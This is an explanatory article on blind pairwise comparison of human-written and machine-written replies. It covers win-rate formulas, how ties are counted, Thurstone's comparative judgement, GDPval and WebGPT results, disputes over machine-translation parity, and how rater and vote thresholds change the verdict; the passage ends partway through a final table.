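# Blind pairwise comparison of human-written and machine-written replies

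## What is a blind comparison of a human and a machine reply?

Blind pairwise comparison is a method for judging how well a language model writes. A rater reads a message and two replies, one from a person and one from a model, and picks the better reply without knowing which is which. The model's win rate over many comparisons is a measure of whether it writes as well as people do.

In this invented example, someone asks on a baking forum, "My sourdough starter smells of nail varnish remover. Have I killed it?" A regular on the forum answers, "Nope, it's just hungry. Feed it twice a day for a bit and it'll come round." A language model answers the same question, "Your starter is almost certainly fine! That smell is a sign that the yeast has run out of food. Keep a spoonful, throw away the rest, and feed it equal weights of flour and water every twelve hours. If you ever see pink or orange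 streaks, bin it." The rater sees the question and both answers, in random order and without names, and has to choose between them.

The forum question is the message. The regular's answer is the human reference, meaning the human-written reply that the machine's reply has to beat. The comparison is blind because nobody tells the rater who or what wrote each reply, though the rater may of course guess. Some researchers also let raters call a tie, which normally counts as half a win for each side. The formula in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) is the usual one:

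win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

If the model wins 96 of 200 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 84, its win rate is 53%. Researchers speak of parity when the win rate is close enough to 50% that chance could explain the gap, or when it falls within a margin they set beforehand.

On the social network X, both people and language models write Community Notes, short corrections that appear under misleading posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared the platform's helpfulness scores for 1,020 pairs of human and machine notes on the same posts, so nobody chose between two notes directly. The machine's note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.2% to 55.3%. The interval includes 50%, so neither clearly did better. When the researchers gave every post equal weight, the machine's win rate dropped to 46.4%.

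A round is one batch of comparisons, after which the researchers may change the model, the raters or the pairs before the next. A quality threshold is a minimum standard that a human reference, a rater, a vote or the final win rate has to meet. On the baking forum, a threshold might require the human reference to come from someone who has kept a starter alive. Without a threshold, the model could win a comparison just because the human reply was a joke.

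### Better, or more human?

A rater who is asked "Which reply is better?" makes a preference judgment, and one who is asked "Which reply did a machine write?" makes a detection judgment. Identifying the machine's reply doesn't determine which reply a rater prefers. In the sourdough example, a rater may well recognize the machine's reply from the cheerful exclamation mark and the complete set of instructions, and still choose it because a worried baker can use the quantities and the warning about pink streaks. Another rater who is just as certain which reply is the machine's may prefer the regular's because it is short and sounds like it comes from experience.

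In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked students and researchers who work with language models which answers were human and which they preferred. Five raters distinguished human answers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, from those of the model GPT-4o at least 99% of the time. Yet on 100 emotional questions from the same site, three of four raters preferred the machine's answers. Some of the human answers were mean-spirited, which the raters disliked. The two judgments are not independent, however, because elsewhere in the study, raters who could recognise the human text tended to prefer it. Wang and colleagues suspect a bias towards fellow humans.

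Readers' preferences can also influence their guesses about which text is the machine's. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared human and machine translations of the same passages. They identified the machine's version in only 17 of 30 pairs, which is no better than guessing. They preferred the human version in 19 of 30, a lead that chance could produce in so small a sample. But in 28 of the 30 pairs they thought the translation they preferred was the human one, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the machine's. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers found the machine's text easier to read in roughly 70% of pairs, and tended to assume that a person had written whichever text was easier to read. When unpractised readers guess which text is human, they may be doing little more than choosing the one they prefer. Practice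 matters a good deal. The literature review in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) lists experiments in which ordinary readers scored 50–52%, and others in which people who write with language models every day did very well.

In a Turing test, the judge also tries to detect the machine, but can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator hold five-minute conversations with a person and a machine simultaneously and then name the human. In the transcripts that make up *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the interrogator saw the two conversations on a split screen. In the 2025 study, GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time when told to adopt a humanlike persona. Jones and Bergen also call these figures win rates, but a win in their test means the machine was mistaken for the human. An interrogator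 on the baking forum would ask follow-up questions about the jar and the kitchen to identify the human, and would not judge whose advice was better.

### Why a choice and not a score out of ten?

Suppose two raters score the sourdough replies. One gives the regular's reply 6 and the model's 8, while a stricter rater gives them 3 and 5. Both prefer the model's reply by two points. But if the strict rater happened to score mostly machine replies and the lenient one mostly human replies, the model's average would be lowered just by who scored it. Choosing between two replies requires no shared scale, so a rater's general strictness doesn't affect the result.

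Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, argue that in exam marking it does not matter where a judge would place either essay on a scale, as long as the judge can perceive the difference between them. Without such comparisons, exam boards need mark schemes, training and monitoring to cancel out judges' individual leanings. Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, treat it as an established finding that people are better at comparing two objects than at judging each one alone.

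There is decent evidence that people agree more when they compare items side by side than when they judge each one separately. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers were right 73% of the time when they sorted short student answers into categories and 86% of the time when they compared the same answers with one another. Their agreement rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Side-by-side judging also raised agreement among translation annotators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) and among experts assessing paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026).

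Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *JudgmentBench*. They had the model Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality, and asked 51 lawyers to judge it, on some tasks by choosing between pairs and on others by scoring against detailed criteria. The choices favoured the higher-level version 66.9% of the time, and the scores 54.2%. Lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to make a choice and 4.7 minutes to complete a scoring. But the better versions also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge new pairs in which the length difference was reversed, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the best versions was associated with length. They point out that length may be part of quality in legal work, so this doesn't prove a bias, but it remains unclear how much of the advantage of paired choices came from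 recognising better work. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gives some reason for concern. It found that language models acting as judges drifted towards assertive, wordy and flattering replies when they had to choose between replies, and resisted these distractions much better when they scored each reply separately.

A choice also leaves out information, because it records which reply was preferred but not whether either was good. If both sourdough replies had given dangerous advice, one of them would still have won. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) found a medical version of this problem in *Preferred, Not Safer*. They collected 26,804 blind choices between models' answers to clinical questions from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The model that ranked highest on preference, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings,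 while the model ranked just below it failed in 7.2%. The models did not all face the same cases, so this comparison is imperfect. In a subset of about 5,200 choices, the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one 46.0% of the time. It scored lower in only 4.0% of the choices, and the rest of the 46.0% were ties. Most of the ties may be pairs of equally harmless answers, but the choices alone cannot distinguish them from pairs of equally dangerous ones.

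A forced choice also does not record how sure the rater was. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows formally that a decisive answer and an undecided rater's answer look identical in the data. One remedy is to offer more options, such as the "Both Good" and "Both Bad" answers available to listeners who compared synthetic voices for *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026). Wang and colleagues let their raters reject all the answers. The one rater who did not side with the machine on the emotional Zhihu questions disliked both the human and the machine answers in 22% of cases, which an ordinary win rate would not have shown.

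### From handwriting samples to school essays

The method is nearly a century old. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that the same observer, looking at the same two specimens on different occasions, sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure such qualities.

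He supposed that each specimen produces an impression of quality that wobbles around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. When two specimens are close in quality, the wobble often reverses their order and the choices split almost evenly. When they are far apart, it hardly ever does. The split therefore reveals the distance:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

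S₁ and S₂ are the typical values of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their wobbles, and r is the correlation between the wobbles within a single comparison. The term x₁₂ is the share of choices that specimen 1 wins, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the simplest version, the wobbles are uncorrelated and equal in size. If that size is the unit of measurement, the right-hand side becomes 1.41 × x₁₂, and a specimen that wins 76% of the time lies one unit above the other. The Bradley–Terry formula behind many of today's model rankings is closely related.

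The correlation r captures the argument about strict and lenient raters on a smaller scale. Thurstone noted that an observer in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, so the two impressions rise together and their order tends to stay the same. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective", though it allowed formal checks of internal consistency.

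Two of Thurstone's conditions matter for comparing people with machines. First, researchers have to specify what the observer is judging, because "better" can combine several different verdicts. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with a model's rewrites of them and leaned clearly towards the rewrites on clarity and excitement, but only slightly on authenticity. Second, the law strictly describes one person repeating the same comparison. Thurstone warned that it applies to a group only if the members are not divided by prejudices, with some favouring a particular feature of the specimens and others disliking it. Human and machine writing can divide a group in this way. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing tended to reject prompted text that detection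 software found machine-like, while general readers with a college education did not.

Paired comparison came late to education. Exam boards in England have used it since 1996 to check their standards against one another, and Alastair Pollitt proposed it as a replacement for marking in 2004. In Whitehouse and Pollitt's study, 23 teachers and examiners compared pairs drawn from 564 geography essays, and the resulting rank order had a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. Walland and Benton (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. Their judges compared English essays by 16-year-olds and were told to go by overall impression, not to re-mark the essays. Reliability reached 0.87 after about 19 judgements per essay. However, a simplified marking scheme with three independent markers per essay reached 0.84 in less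 than a third of the time. The two coefficients are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that part of the benefit comes from pooling several people's opinions, whether they compare essays or score them.

Schools still use the method, and AI is beginning to replace human judges. No More Marking, a company that provides the service, reports in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that human judges agree with one another about 85% of the time and with language models about 80% of the time. The company now recommends leaving 90% of the judgements to AI.

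### What the human reply adds

Most pairwise testing of language models today involves no human writer. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the website Chatbot Arena, where users talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and rate them by personal preference. The clinicians above also compared models with each other, and the lawyers compared pieces of work by the same model. Leaving out the human writer is convenient, because nobody has to find a person to write the other reply, and it is enough for ranking models.

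But the ranking is only relative to the models being compared. A 60% win rate against last year's model means little to anyone who never used that model, which will soon be obsolete. A human reference stays the same while models change, and a result such as "raters preferred the machine's answer to the forum regular's 53% of the time" needs no explanation. However, the reference is only as good as the person who wrote it, so beating the bad-tempered Zhihu answers is a modest achievement.

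The main alternative to asking raters is a static classifier, a model trained once on a large, fixed collection of labelled text and then run unchanged on new text. The best-known kind is the detector, which estimates whether a machine wrote a text. A classifier needs no rater and no second reply, and it can process thousands of texts in the time a person takes to read one pair. However, it may not work well on new kinds of machine writing that differ from its training text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the texts that models had written from a prompt alone, but only 3% of those from models with further training on books. When Wang and colleagues changed the writing only through prompts, asking models to avoid the usual signs of machine writing, 19 of the 26 automatic detection methods they tried became less accurate.

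## How is a comparison run, from the prompt to the vote?

To run the sourdough comparison, somebody has to pick the question, find a person to answer it, prompt a model, remove the names, shuffle the order and decide what to ask the rater. Each of these decisions can change the win rate. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to make them for GDPval, which tests whether models can produce the documents that professionals write at work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) drew the tasks in *GDPval* from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years of experience, and released 220 of them publicly.

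The poster *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The concierge must turn a Word file of instructions and another of screenshots into a PDF guide for colleagues who book accommodation for new members. The request is the message, the finished PDF is a reply, and the professionals who compare two of these PDFs are the raters.

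### Choosing the messages

A win rate applies only to the kinds of messages used in the comparison. Researchers can take whatever people ask, as on the baking forum, or decide in advance which kinds of message to include and in what proportion. Patwardhan and colleagues decided in advance, starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From the occupations in each sector that mostly involve digital work, they picked up to five with the highest total wages. The open set has five tasks for every occupation, so concierges, who together earn about $1.8 billion a year, count as much as registered nurses, who earn about $323 billion.

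In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general test around shares of GDP or a list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, and their own test leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Their objection is mainly about which work matters, but leaving out a sector can also change the score. Government, for example, was one of the sectors where the strongest models in GDPval came close to parity.

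The format of the replies seems to matter even more. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives win rates by file type for Claude Opus 4.1, the Anthropic model that ranked first in 2025. It won 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. If half the tasks had called for plain text and half for PDFs, Claude's win rate would have been 30%. The Decoder suspects that neat layout impressed raters even when the content was no better. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so format may not explain the whole gap. Still, the plain-text win rate is probably a better starting point than the overall rate for judging how well a model writes.

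Researchers also choose how much detail each message contains. Raters considered 89% of the open GDPval tasks well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the attached files, GPT-5 did worse. Most real requests, including the one about the sourdough starter, are closer to the shortened versions.

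### Getting the two replies

Researchers can use existing human replies as references or commission new ones. Existing replies are cheap and natural, but their writers may have spent thirty seconds on them. In GDPval, the expert who wrote each task also wrote the human reply, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*. The experts put the average working time for the open tasks at 404 minutes, nearly seven hours.

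This arrangement may favour the human, who wrote the request and knows what it was supposed to mean, while the model has only the wording and the attached files. As a safeguard, a reviewer from the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could complete the task with the information provided. Each task also has only one human reference, so if the concierge wrote a weaker guide than usual, every model benefits on that task.

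Researchers have to decide how much help the model gets in writing its replies. Patwardhan and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. They ran the competitors' models in their makers' own apps, which handled files better, and gave the OpenAI models web search and a tool for running code. Each model attempted each task three times so that one lucky or unlucky attempt would not decide the outcome.

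Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its performance by up to 6.1 percentage points. A prompt that told it to check its documents, partly by turning them into images and looking at them, added 5 points to its win rate. The prompt also eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. The researchers also had GPT-5 produce four replies and pick the best one. A win rate obtained this way reflects the performance of the model together with its prompt and the selection step, so someone who types the same request into a chat window may get a worse reply.

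### Hiding the author and shuffling the order

Researchers then remove anything that names the author, such as usernames, file names and document properties. They can also make the replies look alike, for instance by using one font for both or deleting a sentence that contains the model's name. This makes the author harder to guess but changes the text that raters are supposed to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues cleaned the file names but left style and content alone, so the experts may still have recognised some of the models.

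The order of the two replies should be random for every pair. Suppose the model and the human are equally good, but in one comparison out of ten the rater picks whichever reply comes first. If the model's reply always comes first, its win rate will be 55%. With a random order it will be 50%, because the careless votes split evenly between the two. Researchers can also show every pair in both orders to different raters, which balances the positions exactly but requires more votes. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report how they ordered the replies. They write that "items were not randomized", but this seems to refer to the sequence of tasks.

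### Wording the question

GDPval's raters had to decide which reply better fulfilled the request, given the reference files. A question like this focuses raters on the instructions. The golf club asked for screenshots, so a guide without them should lose even if it is more pleasant to read. If the researchers had asked which guide a concierge would rather use on a busy shift, the shorter one might have won.

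Researchers can give raters a checklist or let them weigh everything themselves. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that GDPval's experts used detailed rubrics, but Patwardhan and colleagues describe rubrics only for the automated judge they built as a cheaper substitute. They also say the experts often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Without a checklist, each expert has to decide how much a missing screenshot matters compared with an ugly layout.

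The number of replies a rater sees at once also matters. In the first version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) wrote that raters ranked "two or more" unlabelled replies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes GDPval scores, describes a choice between exactly two. Ranking several replies is efficient, since a rater who ranks one human reply and four machine replies produces four comparisons between human and machine. However, misjudging the human reply can distort all four.

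### Allowing or forbidding ties

GDPval's raters could call the model's reply better than the human's, as good as it, or worse. When researchers forbid ties, the result partly depends on what undecided raters do. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons the model wins 400, ties 150 and loses 450. If the raters who would have called a tie choose at random, the model gets about 475 wins, or 47.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same figure. But if two thirds of those raters choose the model's reply, perhaps because it looks tidier, the model gets 500 wins, as many as the human.

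Allowing ties avoids this problem, though some raters will use the option to get out of a hard decision. The researchers also have to decide how to count the ties.

### Asking for a reason

A vote alone doesn't show why a reply lost. GDPval's raters also wrote a justification for every choice. Writing one could easily double the work in a quick comparison of two forum answers, but it matters less when an average comparison takes over an hour, as it did in GDPval. Asking for reasons may also affect the choice, because raters can point out a missing page more easily than a dull style.

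Patwardhan and colleagues read through justifications, settled on three groups of faults, and had a model sort all the justifications into them. Their detailed counts add up to the following percentages of each model's samples:

| Model | Instructions not followed | Formatting errors | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.0% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
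| Grok 4 | 22.6% | 9.0% | 3.2% |

For all four models, the most common fault was failing to follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often left out promised files, failed to use the supplied data, or used the wrong format. Factual errors were comparatively rare, though experts may have missed some.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and they repeated this on their poster. They dropped the claim from the final paper, and the counts there don't support it. Formatting was a bigger problem for GPT-5 than for Claude, but GPT-5 failed to follow instructions more often than it made formatting errors.

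The labels also don't explain many of the losses. They cover about 15% of Claude's samples, but raters preferred the human reply 52.4% of the time. Some justifications were probably too vague to classify, and some machine replies may have lost without a definite error. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine the GPT-5 replies that had lost. They most often judged the reply acceptable but weaker than the human one. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's reply was better.

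### Recording the vote

In GDPval, three raters from the relevant occupation judged each of the three replies that a model produced for a task. That makes nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 over the 220 tasks. These are less informative than comparisons on 1,980 separate tasks would be, because each group of nine uses the same request and human reference.

When Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often raters agreed, they coded a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Researchers can keep every vote in this form or store only the majority verdict on each reply. Storing only the verdict is simpler, but it makes a reply that won by two votes to one look the same as a reply that won all three. It also helps to record who cast each vote and which reply came first, so that researchers can check whether a rater always chose the reply on the left. Another useful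 record is how long the rater took. OpenAI's staff monitored how long the experts spent on their work, and reviewers flagged careless submissions.

### How ties change the headline

In GDPval's main 2025 result, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as "just over half the tasks", then corrected it to "just under half" in the final paper. The 47.6% counts every tie as a full success for the model, but the paper's calculation of cost savings defines the win rate as the share of replies that experts rated better than the human's. According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard lists wins separately from wins plus ties. Epoch's own chart shows only wins by default.

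The 1,000 invented comparisons, with 400 wins for the model, 150 ties and 450 losses, show how much the choice matters:

| How ties count | Model's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (wins only) | 40% | 45% |
| As half a win | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| As a full win (wins plus ties) | 55% | 60% |
| Removed from the total | 47.1% | 52.9% |

A company could truthfully announce that this model matches or beats professionals 55% of the time, and a sceptic could say that it beats them only 40% of the time, because 15% of the comparisons were ties. The professionals won the other 45%, more than the model did.

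The table also shows why 50% is the wrong line for parity unless ties count as half or drop out of the total. When the model and the human win equally often, the scores are:

wins plus ties = 50% + ½ × share of ties

wins only = 50% − ½ × share of ties

If 15% of comparisons are ties, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 57.5% when ties are counted with wins and 42.5% when only wins are counted. But Patwardhan and colleagues' poster uses 50% as the parity line for scores that include ties, so a model just above 50% may lose more often than it wins.

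Subtracting a wins-plus-ties score from 100% gives the share of losses, even when the number of ties is unknown. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it lost to the professionals more often than it beat them, however many of the others were ties.

### GDPval scores since 2025

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons with the professionals. It lost about 26%, so it won more often than it lost unless nearly half the comparisons were ties. The poster describes the method as blind comparison by experts, so this score appears to come from human raters, as the 2025 scores did.

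OpenAI's latest published scores appear to be those in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April. Counting wins and ties together, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. GPT-5.5 would be ahead of the professionals unless about 70% of the comparisons were ties, which seems unlikely. But OpenAI does not report wins separately or say who did the judging. It also has an automated judge, so experts may not have cast these votes, and the scores may not have been measured in the same way throughout the rise from 47.6% to 84.9%. Small differences between the April scores may not mean much either, since GPT-5.5 Pro, the more powerful version, scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary one.

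Other organisations also publish scores under similar names. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had Claude Opus 4.8 in first place with 1,890 points and GPT-5.5 in second with 1,769. These are Elo ratings, which were borrowed from chess and depend on each model's results against the others. The 121-point lead means that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5, but it isn't a win rate against human professionals.

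OpenAI has since put more emphasis on other tests. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported in October that the company's announcement of GPT-6 Astra contained no GDPval score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites other tests of computer use and professional work, including OSWorld and Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional tasks with several steps. OpenAI cited Agents' Last Exam again when GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). That figure measures progress between models and, unlike a GDPval win rate, doesn't show how often experts would choose the model's work over a colleague's.

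## What quality thresholds are set, and how do they change the verdict?

Experienced professionals wrote the human references in GDPval. If first-year trainees had written them, the same models would presumably have won more often. A quality threshold for the human reference, the rater, the individual vote or the final win rate can change the verdict on the same model.

### How good the human has to be

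Suppose a model wins exactly half of 1,000 comparisons with replies from the baking forum. A fifth of the human replies are jokes or one-liners, and the model wins 90% of its comparisons with those. If the researchers leave them out, the model has 320 wins in 800 comparisons, and its win rate drops from 50% to 40%. The 50% figure compares the model with the replies someone who posts on the forum can expect, while the 40% figure compares it with replies from people who are trying to help. The researchers have to set the exclusion rule before they see the votes, because otherwise they could turn a draw into a human win by discarding weak human replies.

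*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested a model of the same name, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and write answers with references. The questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The paper compared the model's answers with those of paid demonstrators, who researched each question in the same text-based browser as the model, and with the top-voted Reddit answer to each question. The best model won 56% of its comparisons with the demonstrators and 69% of those with the Reddit answers.

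The model was slightly ahead of the demonstrators and ahead of the Reddit users by more than two to one. The demonstrators were paid and had a search tool, while a Reddit user may have answered from memory. Taking only the top-voted answer is a kind of quality threshold, but forum voters can reward an answer for being early or funny.

The two comparisons differed in more than who wrote the human answers. Reddit answers rarely come with references, so Nakano and colleagues removed the references from the model's answers before that comparison. They also hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions. These changes may explain some of the 13-point gap. In both comparisons, the model wrote 64 answers to each question and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the one to submit, a selection step the demonstrators didn't have.

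One advantage of the Reddit answers as references was that other researchers had already used them. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) had compared an earlier system with answers from the same forum, and the system won only 23% of the time. Researchers can still measure progress against a weak reference if they all use the same one, even if beating it proves little about how a system compares with the best human writers.

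In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz, *Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?*, in which readers picked the passage they liked better from each of five pairs. More than 86,000 people took part, and the result was 54% for the machine. With so many readers, chance can't explain the lead. But the quiz had only five pairs, and a different five might have given a different winner, however many readers took part.

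The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude chose the human passages. According to the newspaper, the AI had to find "an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version. So an AI set the quality threshold for the human passages, and the machine's passage was a response to a finished human text written for another purpose. The blogger didn't find all the human samples especially good, and thought any reader of modern American poetry would immediately recognise one of them, which would mean the comparison wasn't blind for those readers.

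Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* calls the quiz a "deeply defective experiment" and doubts that it measured preference. The newsletter argues that most people want to prefer human writing, so they first guess which passage is human and then choose that one. If they mistake smooth prose for a sign of a human author, machine writing can win because readers fail to recognize it. This is possible, but the quiz can't show whether the guess or the preference came first. Read Max also concedes that most people probably do think well-prompted machine writing reads better.

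A reader adds in a comment under the newsletter that a single paragraph doesn't show language models' greatest weakness, keeping control of a longer narrative. Machine translation researchers had encountered a similar problem eight years earlier.

### Who may judge

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. They had bilingual crowdworkers score the translations one sentence at a time, without the rest of the article. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the human and machine translations, which the system achieved.

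In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations from the same test, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole document. Some raters judged accuracy against the Chinese original, and others judged only the fluency of the English.

| What the translators judged | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
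|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

With ties counted as half, the machine's win rate on accuracy fell from about 54% on single sentences to about 43% on whole documents. The machine's lead on single sentences could have been chance, so even professionals did not reject the claim of parity when they judged accuracy one sentence at a time, as Microsoft's crowdworkers had, but they rejected it once they could read the whole text. Some mistakes only show up across a whole document. In one article cited by Läubli and colleagues, the machine translated the name of an app in several different ways, each passable on its own. On fluency, the professionals preferred the human translation even for single sentences.

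In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of rater expertise more directly by having both professional translators and non-experts rank the translations. The professionals saw a wider gap in quality between the human and machine translations than the non-experts did. The researchers also noticed that about half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back. The human translations were clearly better on the sentences originally written by Chinese journalists.

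The Microsoft claim therefore depended on lenient choices about the raters, the unit of text and the messages, and it failed when other researchers made stricter ones. The crowdworkers weren't necessarily careless, because a bilingual person can read every sentence attentively and still miss what a translator notices.

Researchers therefore use separate tools to catch carelessness and lack of skill. An attention check is a comparison with an obvious answer, such as a pair in which one reply is about sourdough and the other about car insurance. In translation tests, researchers often damage a good translation on purpose and see whether the rater marks it down. These checks remove bots and people who click without reading. One check isn't enough, because someone who chooses at random passes it half the time. With five checks, only one random clicker in 32 passes them all.

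If careless raters stay in, their votes pull the result towards 50%. Assuming that the order of the replies is random and that c is the share of careless votes:

observed win rate = (1 − c) × attentive raters' win rate + c × 50%

If attentive raters choose the model's reply 40% of the time, and 30% of all votes are careless and split evenly, the observed win rate is 43%. Careless votes move the win rate toward 50%, which helps whichever side is losing, so a company that wants to announce parity has little reason to look for them.

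A screening test before the comparison removes people who lack the necessary knowledge. For the sourdough question, it might ask what a starter needs after a week in the fridge. This makes sense if the aim is to find out which advice is correct, but not if the aim is to find out which reply a worried beginner would rather get, because the test removes the people whose opinion matters. Researchers can also bias the result by admitting only raters whose practice choices match their own. For example, a researcher who dislikes exclamation marks will select raters who dislike them too, and the raters' agreement will look like evidence of good judgement.

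### Which votes count

On an open website, researchers know almost nothing about the raters, so they mostly have to filter votes. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) ran a public arena to test which language models write the most "slop", its term for stiff, repetitive prose. Visitors saw two texts written for the same task, such as an email declining a discount, with the models' names hidden and the sides shuffled. They picked the sloppier text or marked both. Models wrote all the texts, so the votes don't measure parity with people, but a comparison with human replies could use the same filters.

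The arena checked that visitors were human and set a minimum time between seeing the texts and voting. The two sourdough replies come to about 70 words, which take most people 15 to 20 seconds to read, so somebody who votes after two seconds can't have read both. A ten-second minimum would exclude that vote, but not a random vote from someone who waited longer. For two long essays, ten seconds would exclude almost nobody, so the minimum has to rise with the length of the texts.

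Roongta and colleagues also limited how fast visitors could vote and how many votes they counted from each visitor. Such a cap can change the result substantially. Suppose 100 visitors to the baking comparison cast five votes each and split evenly, and then one fan of the forum casts 200 votes, all for the human. The model's win rate drops from 50% to 36%, but with a cap of five votes per visitor it drops only to 49.5%.

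Filters also make the totals harder to follow, and SlopBench's don't add up. The arena's counter showed 1,587 accepted votes, of which 1,209 picked one text and 378 marked both. Each vote involves two models, so there should be 3,174 entries in the models' records. The 18 models in the study had only 2,914, so 260 entries, or about 8%, are missing.

Roongta and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The arena included more models than the 18 they studied, so some votes may have involved models outside the study, and the cap on votes per visitor may have removed others. They couldn't find out which, because the raw vote log isn't public. They therefore based their analysis on the 2,914 entries and did not treat 1,587 as the sample size. That was sensible, but outsiders still can't check whether the votes the filters removed were bad. A public log that kept the rejected votes, with the reason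 for each rejection, would have settled that question.

Even the votes that passed the filters gave little evidence that the models differed. Roongta and colleagues simulated an arena in which all 18 models were equally sloppy and calculated the range that would contain 90% of the ratings. If the real models were equally sloppy, about 16 of their 18 ratings should fall inside that range, and 15 did. The voters were unscreened, unpaid volunteers, and the filters could establish only that they were probably human and had probably had time to read.

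### Where the final bar stands

Once the votes are in, researchers still have to decide what counts as success. The 1,000 invented comparisons from the discussion of ties gave the model a win rate of 47.5%. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44.6% to 50.4%. The same result passes some bars and fails others:

| Bar | What the interval has to do | Verdict |
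|---|---|---|
| Better than the human | Lie entirely above 50% | Fails |
| Not worse by more than 5 points | Lie entirely above 45% | Fails narrowly |
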